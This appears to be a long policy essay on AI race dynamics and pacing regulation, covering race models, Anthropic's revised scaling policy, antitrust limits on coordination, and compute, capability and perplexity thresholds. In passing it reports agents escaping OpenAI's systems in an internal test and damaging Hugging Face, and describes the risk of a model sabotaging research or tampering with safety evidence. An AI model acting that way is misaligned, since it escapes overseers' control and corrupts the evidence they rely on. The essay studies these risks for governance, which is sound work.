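### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best known of these models, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

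A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, the teams differ so much in capability that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams face the same decision. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

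- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. It therefore gains ε × es/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε in those cases. It therefore loses ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(n·e), with a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it expects to suffer less from its own carelessness, while its gain from cutting corners stays the same. When enmity falls to e = 0.5, safety rises, with two teams choosing complete safety and five choosing 0.4.

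The model is useful for showing which changes make a race more or less dangerous. Its percentages aren't forecasts, because it assumes that there is a single winner and that all the teams understand the danger and agree about its size.

### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners because they have no other way to win. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. The table gives the probability of disaster for four cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

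| Case | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Public knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the third row, where skill matters more, but it is safer than private knowledge in the last row. Enmity is low there, so a leader needs only a modest lead to feel secure.

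The result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that assumption with a probability of winning, in a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is a number the paper calls decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and his co-authors.

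More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Public knowledge of each side's capability is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this happens above a decisiveness of m = 6. Below that, two closely matched states that can see each other's capability take more care, since cutting corners gains them little. They also find that when the loser's work can cause a disaster too, which seems closer to AI, both sides are more careless because neither can make the world safe through its own caution.

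Emery-Xu and his co-authors use historical examples to illustrate how public information can either calm a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Public information would have calmed that race. In contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped up the American satellite program because it showed that the two countries were close. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

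This complicates the case for disclosure in AI regulation. If developers must publish test results, each company learns how close its rivals are, and the leading companies are close. They are also improving a known kind of system, which Emery-Xu and his co-authors associate with high decisiveness. But secrecy makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and his co-authors point out, and companies need trust to agree on more safety than the race would produce.

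### A rule that binds only one side

Opponents of national rules often warn that the rules will hand the lead to someone less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't cover this case, but it can be worked out from the paper's assumptions. Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, where neither knows its own capability or the other's. Suppose a law forces one team to choose complete safety, and the other knows it. If the free team chooses s, it wins with probability 1 − s²/2. Its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2), which is highest when s is about 0.82.

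The free team now wins two-thirds of the races instead of half, so the lead moves to the less careful team. Yet the probability of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent, because a team with a slower rival has less reason to cut corners. Even the bound team does better, with an expected payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25. But once its rival has become more careful, the bound team could raise its payoff to 0.43 by lowering its own safety to about 0.7. The rival would expect this, so the commitment works only if the bound team can't escape it.

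The conclusion reverses if the free team doesn't believe in the danger. Suppose it chooses a safety level of 0.2 whatever the careful team does. If the careful team chooses 0.5, the probability of disaster is 73 percent. If a law pushes the careful team to complete safety, the free team wins 98 percent of the time, and the probability of disaster rises to 78 percent. People who disagree about one-sided rules may therefore be disagreeing about whether the unregulated rival fears an accident.

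*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people react to a rival's choices, using a race game that 338 participants played in pairs. In each round a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further one.

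The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. Players facing a maximum of 90 percent chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60 percent. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. For a player who was level in the race and had played safe in the previous round, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 percent. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

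This fits the idea that a rival with a comfortable lead relaxes, but the support is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs repeating with these patterns as its predictions. Also, the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, while an AI disaster would harm other people as well.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of technology races between states, finds that when the two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A rule that slows only the leader makes it easier for the lagging state to catch up.

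### How long a leader can wait

If everyone's capability is public, the safety level Δ/e means that a leader can give up as much as its whole lead for safety, but no more. The size of the real leads is uncertain. Amodei's estimate of a few months between the leading American companies and MIRI's estimate of six months between the United States and China are both judgements by people with a position in the debate.

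If they are roughly right, American companies bound by the same law could wait longer than any one of them could alone, but still not very long. Amodei's proposed delay of 60 to 90 days for each new frontier model would use up a six-month lead after two or three models if Chinese developers lost no time. They would probably lose some, because followers learn from the leader's published methods and released models.

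Open-weight models are harder to restrain because their weights are public, and a rule addressed to the developer has little effect once other people have copies. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead in AI to China, where open-weight models are closing the gap, but it doesn't say how large the gap is. A government could use that figure to estimate how long a dangerous capability will stay with a few companies it can regulate.

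The pauses of 2026 were too short to show whether a company that holds back loses its position. Anthropic still released two new models six weeks after OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's own delay affects the training of its next model and leaves those two on sale, so the company gives up much less than it would by withholding a finished product.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

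Anthropic's safety policy shows how the prospect of competition can change a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment, made in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

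Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

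An appendix describes what remains of the commitment. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

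None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. In the race model, a narrow lead makes a leader give up most of its precautions. Anthropic can still choose to wait, as its six-week delay in November suggests. The July 2026 version of the policy keeps the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons for the change besides competition. It says that its capability thresholds proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubts that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example, it cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes protection against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

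Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. The two-team calculation supports part of this complaint, since a binding commitment makes the rival more careful, but a policy that its author can rewrite gives the rival no reason to be. The calculation also suggests that a government could leave even the company it binds better off by making the commitment hard to escape.

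### The employees' letter and antitrust law

Many people inside the companies want that kind of help. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

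Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of signatures taken soon after publication. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz notes that xAI is absent. He supports the letter, but also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks it understates the danger. The letter is good evidence that senior staff at rival companies feel unable to slow down alone, but weaker evidence that they would accept a particular limit, since a company gives up nothing by asking for tools. Axios adds that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

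The companies could try to agree on a slower pace, but antitrust law makes this risky. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, they would limit what customers can buy, much as a cartel does when it restricts output. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

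Under antitrust law, each company may still pause on its own, and rivals may jointly ask the government for a rule, as the employees did. Sharing safety research is usually less legally risky than agreeing on release dates or the size of training runs, though such agreements would do more to slow the race. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, named antitrust as one of the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown.

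In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws nevertheless urged the companies to coordinate. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calls coordinated pacing probably the only mechanism that can prevent a catastrophe. The letter does not exempt the companies from federal antitrust law. Congress could grant an exemption. The Justice Department could also announce in advance that it would not challenge an agreement, but private parties could still sue. A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement.

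*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a laboratory should pause in that situation. But the statement they were given did not mention rivals, so the survey doesn't show how many would still want a laboratory to pause while its competitors carried on.

### The race to the top

Amodei agrees that competition can push safety standards down, but thinks it can also push them up, which he calls the "Race to the Top". If a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and customers and job candidates prefer the company for it, its rivals have a commercial reason to copy the practice. In recruiting, for example, Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies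 almost always become much more interested in the practice.

In a review of its own scaling policy, Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies introduced filters like its own against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI regards the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws. The practice spread, but the timing can't prove that the other companies followed Anthropic's example, since they faced the same public worries.

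The practices that spread were ones companies could adopt without giving up much. Anthropic says it could introduce the stronger safeguards behind its filters on its own and at a reasonable cost. It did not keep its unconditional promise to pause, which might have made it fall behind the frontier, so rivals had no lasting example to copy. In the race model, a filter that customers value barely lowers a company's score, while a long delay lowers it directly. A race to the top can therefore improve many ordinary safeguards without giving alignment research the time it may need.

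The strategy also has a drawback, which Amodei acknowledges. It works best for the leading company, but a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies this, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. To judge that, an outsider would have to compare the safety practices Anthropic spread with the capability progress it caused, and no one can observe what the industry would have looked like without Anthropic.

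### Why restraint may not last

Governments could impose the delays that companies can't agree on, but Koonin doubts they would keep them in place. His reasons are the difficulty of verifying a treaty, national self-interest, and the benefits of AI.

Koonin argues that states keep agreements while compliance requires little sacrifice and abandon them when it requires a lot. He points to the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, which have achieved far less than they aimed to. Restraint on AI would require a greater sacrifice, because capability also brings advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and war. Authoritarian states could secretly break an agreement that democracies would keep in public view. He concludes that an agreement would mainly hold back the countries he would prefer to see lead in AI.

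But self-interest can also favour restraint if leaders believe that winning the race might destroy them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Their choice depends heavily on how bad they think it would be to live under a victorious rival, compared with an AI that no one controls. A front-runner also has more reason to race if it is confident of winning. The 15 percent figure is an assumption, and a government that put the risk at 1 percent could easily decide to race.

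Koonin's historical evidence is also less discouraging for pacing than for a permanent ban. He says nuclear nonproliferation slowed the spread of weapons but did not prevent it. Advocates of pacing want only to slow a technology down, so by their standard that would count as success.

His argument from AI's benefits is about domestic politics. Few people lose anything when their country gives up nuclear weapons, but oncologists, farmers, teachers and software developers all stand to gain from better AI. He doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely. Public anger about AI doesn't change his mind, since he thinks it is directed mostly at energy consumption and at uses such as hiring and policing. Investors strengthen his case, since Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

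The argument is stronger against a halt of decades than against one of months. A limit on new frontier training would leave today's models in service, so a hospital could keep its current diagnostic system and would lose only the improvements that arrived late. A longer delay would increase those losses and the pressure to end it.

### Regulating use and building resilience

If restraint on development won't last, governments can prepare for capable AI instead. Koonin recommends protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, building the capacity to detect and counter hostile systems, and securing the weights of American models. He also wants the United States to stay at the frontier. In his view, a rule that slows Western developers more than others is "strategic abdication".

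The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a similar policy, though they take a calmer view of the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades, giving societies time to adapt, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. Their policy centres on resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm that no one foresaw. They distrust attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they consider hard to enforce and likely to create single points of failure.

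Their example of phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to steal passwords, shows why they prefer defences at the point of use. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the customer wants it for marketing or fraud. An email provider can see suspicious links and senders, and its filters work whichever model wrote the message, even an open-weight model from a country that ignores every American rule. Such defences have an advantage over restraint because they don't depend on rivals' cooperation.

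It works less well against misaligned systems inside the companies that build them. A law on hiring software or medical devices would not have applied to OpenAI's internal test in July. Better defences could have reduced the damage to Hugging Face, but they would have helped only after the agents had left OpenAI's systems.

Some internal failures might never reach an outside defence. Anthropic lists sabotage by AI systems among the risks in its scaling policy, and expects the near-term danger to lie mainly within the large AI companies. A model that does much of a company's research could influence how the company trains the next model, or tamper with the evidence that staff use to judge whether it is safe. Customers would then receive a system that was already faulty before any rule on use applied.

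Koonin's proposals cover part of this gap. He would require American frontier developers to record their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to open those records to a government body. He also sees merit in supervisors who can demand changes before a problem becomes public. These duties apply while a model is still inside the company, so under his own distinction they count as rules on development.

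## Rules triggered by a measured threshold

Any duty on AI developers needs a starting point, because governments don't want to supervise every student who trains a small model. Most proposals set a threshold for a measured quantity, such as the compute used to develop a model or its score on a test. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer may continue only after meeting a stated condition. Nothing changes for models below the threshold, so a legislature can pass the rule before any model reaches it, which appeals to people who worry about regulating too early. The main difficulty is choosing what to measure.

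### From company policies to proposals for everyone

Companies wrote the first rules of this kind for themselves. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the pledge to pause depended on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the company assigns a model to a level by testing it for dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself to other computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger ASL-3.

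Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests to warn that a model was approaching ASL-4. When Opus 4 came out, the policy described the ASL-4 capabilities in general terms and left out the warning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Any series of thresholds can have this problem, because defining the next threshold takes time and models may reach the current one first.

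In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI extended the idea from one company to the whole industry. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails stops training and deploying it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
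5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold.

Companies would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and hold back related research. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law.

They leave open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and what makes a rival's model "similar". The threshold should be high because a pause is so intrusive, but one set too high would miss dangerous models. Similarity could depend on a model's design, size, training data or compute, and a company that had to stop because a competitor's model failed a test would have strong reason to dispute the definition.

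Thresholds returned to the debate after the employees' letter of July 2026. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and giving companies incentives to reallocate resources once they exceed one. Under that plan, development could continue after a company crossed a threshold. Between November 22 and 30, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published three more proposals.

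### Training compute

Compute is the quantity that legislators have used most. Engineers estimate it for a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Before training starts, a developer knows how much compute the run will use but can't yet know how the model will score on any test. An inspector can check the compute figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

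Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary hostile to Amodei, reports a claim that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress uses 10^25, while today's frontier models take about 10^27. If so, the draft would cover models trained with about 1 percent of the compute of frontier models, although Amodei says he wants to regulate frontier companies and spare smaller ones. Adding a revenue test can reduce this problem, as in California, where the heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

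As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold can miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, so that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs 10^26/3^t after t years. After two years, a developer could reach the capability the California law was meant to cover with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninth of the state's threshold. About a month later, the compute needed would fall below the European threshold too. The threefold rate is an assumption, but a realistic one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year.

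Meanwhile, companies spend more on computing, so models well behind the frontier also exceed the threshold. Whether the threshold should go down or up depends on its purpose. Legislators would have to lower it as methods improve if they want to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but raise it as training runs grow if they want to cover only the leading companies. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act, and California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027, but officials still have to decide which purpose the threshold should serve.

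The legal total for training compute also leaves out the computation a model does after training, though developers have made much of their recent progress by letting models reason at length before they answer. A small model can also acquire much of a large one's ability with little training compute by learning from the large model's answers.

### Capability tests

A threshold based on capability applies no matter how little a developer spent to reach it. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on compute, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI.

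To set a threshold, evaluators start from a harm, work out what a person would have to do to cause it, choose tasks that represent the difficult steps, and decide what score would mean that the model gives dangerous help. They can't run the real experiment for a biological weapon, so they rely on substitute tasks and draw cautious conclusions. For example, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company's modelling suggested it "might be possible" to synthesise something like COVID with Opus 4's help.

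Other thresholds are verbal descriptions. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the High level for self-improvement if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Diario TI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since received a High classification for self-improvement. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model meets such a description, and the company that decides has a commercial interest in the result.

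Numerical thresholds have a different problem, because scores vary by chance. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the threshold is 50 correct answers. A model that solves 55 percent of such tasks on average still scores below 50 about 13 percent of the time. If the developer may test it three times on fresh tasks and report the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score below 50 rises to about 35 percent. The rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts and who runs them, as well as the score.

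Tests also saturate, meaning every new model scores close to the maximum. After that, the score can't distinguish a model slightly past the threshold from one far past it. The benchmarks in use for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. If a law had named one of them in 2020, it would now put nearly all commercial models in the same class. An agency can switch to a harder test, but then it must decide which score on the new test matches the old threshold. No test can detect a dangerous capability that its designers didn't think of.

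### Perplexity

That last problem is partly why Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different quantity on November 22. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare their models, and agree on limits, by how well the models predict text. He thinks this ability underlies the others, so it should keep rising even when nobody knows which capability will appear next.

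In pretraining, a language model learns to assign a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. To measure the result, testers take text that the developer kept out of the training data and record the probability p that the model gives to each token that actually follows. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible. Some press reports, including one by Under30CEO (2026), give scores such as 0.91 as "perplexity", which can't be right. Pachocki's post gives them as log-perplexity. The table converts his figures to perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural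 logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

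Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the systems that read models' chains of thought. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't propose a number for the first limit.

A perplexity threshold corrects the main fault of a compute threshold. If a new method lets a developer train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the measured compute falls but the perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who says that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls perplexity a natural metric for many kinds of pacing.

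Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. The most serious for a legal rule is that perplexity doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

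The second weakness is that developers can't easily compare their scores, because they use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose model A divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, and model B divides the same passage into 200 tokens with 0.96. B predicted the passage better despite its higher per-token score, because its total is 200 × 0.96 = 192 and A's is 250 × 0.80 = 200. Dividing the totals by 1,000 bytes and by ln 2 gives comparable scores of 0.289 bits per byte for A and 0.277 for B.

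Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says laboratories may need to report bits per byte for this reason. Microsoft published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. That test set comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, so outsiders can't ordinarily repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

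Third, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity above zero. If that floor is 0.60, a model that moves from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed 38 percent of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes only 13 percent. A regulator that set a limit at 0.70 wouldn't know how large an improvement it was allowing.

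Finally, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Pachocki accepts that it was "not at all clear" beforehand which capabilities would appear at which score. OpenAI can therefore only extrapolate from what happened at a score of 0.76 to what will happen at 0.70.

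A binding limit would also give developers, who can now boast of low perplexity, a reason to keep it high. They could do this by training less on the kind of text in the test set, or by ending pretraining early and spending the saved compute on reinforcement learning. Perplexity has been a reliable guide partly because developers had no reason to inflate it.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his outline of frontier AI legislation on November 30. He sees OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common standard, but would have the state make the decision. His five principles apply to frontier companies, and each has a different trigger.

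| Principle | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A developer begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally | The developer assesses alignment, monitoring and security, and reports serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | A developer has a frontier model | A government agency or licensed third party tests it and may block its training, internal use or release |
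| Embedded evaluators | A company works at the frontier | Outside assessors get continuing, employee-like access |
| Speed limit | A new model is significantly more capable | The company waits before using it to improve later models |
| Pacing the frontier | A model exceeds a capability threshold | An agency blocks training or deployment unless safety and security requirements are met |

The second and fifth principles both let officials block a model. The second requires them to find an unacceptable risk, while the fifth lets them block a highly capable model that lacks matching safeguards, even if nobody has shown that it poses an imminent danger. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Amodei suggests that CAISI, the AI safety body at the US standards institute NIST, could set the thresholds, but he gives no values for them.

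Mowshowitz doubts that the first two principles have much force. In his review of the essay, he says he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate scaling policy of its own. Major laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, so a law requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences.

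### The waiting period

The fourth principle, the most precise, would legally require every frontier company to wait, as Anthropic does voluntarily for 14 days. The required wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially. It aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents Anthropic's own wait as an experiment.

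Suppose a company takes 120 days to get from one frontier model to the next. If all capability research stops during the wait, the cycle becomes 120 days plus the wait. In practice, the company can continue the research with older models. If the research then runs at a fraction f of its speed with the new model, a wait of W days adds only (1 − f) × W days to the cycle. The last column of the table assumes f = 0.5.

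| Wait | Cycle if work stops | Cycle if older models work at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 127 days (6% longer) |
| 60 days | 180 days (50% longer) | 150 days (25% longer) |
| 90 days | 210 days (75% longer) | 165 days (38% longer) |

The middle column is therefore an upper limit. Human researchers also keep working, and a company can use the time to prepare experiments for the new model to run later.

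The waiting period has a larger effect if AI shortens the development cycle. With a 30-day cycle, a 60-day wait would triple the time between models if work stopped during the wait. Older models would also help less if each new one were much better at research than the last. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because a fixed wait has little effect on slow progress and a large effect on runaway progress. Häggström's figure of 84 days is the total delay, but a legislator might care more about having a minimum interval between models so that people can examine each one.

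The rule still needs a threshold, because someone must decide when a model has "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release its progress in small steps, none of them significant on its own. The law would also have to define when the wait begins. Anthropic starts it after training, but developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, and some of these may be more capable than the previous model. If the rule didn't cover these versions, a company could use a nearly finished model for months before the wait began.

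### OpenAI's limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and raising the limit as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. They also propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity together with other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

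In their first principle, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. A limit based on this principle might have to remain even after researchers solved alignment, when MIRI's halt could end. Altman wrote in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

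Perplexity is a poor measure for a limit set "relative to people". In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted text better than people did. Such a limit needs a different measure, and Altman and Brockman don't say which evaluations would provide it.

Unlike Amodei's plan, OpenAI's gives government no specific role and relies on shared standards among developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants binding rules because a single company that ignored a voluntary standard could endanger the public. But both plans depend on the same threshold, which has not been set. Even an agency with full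 legal powers would have to choose it, a decision OpenAI leaves to the industry.

### Governance misspecification

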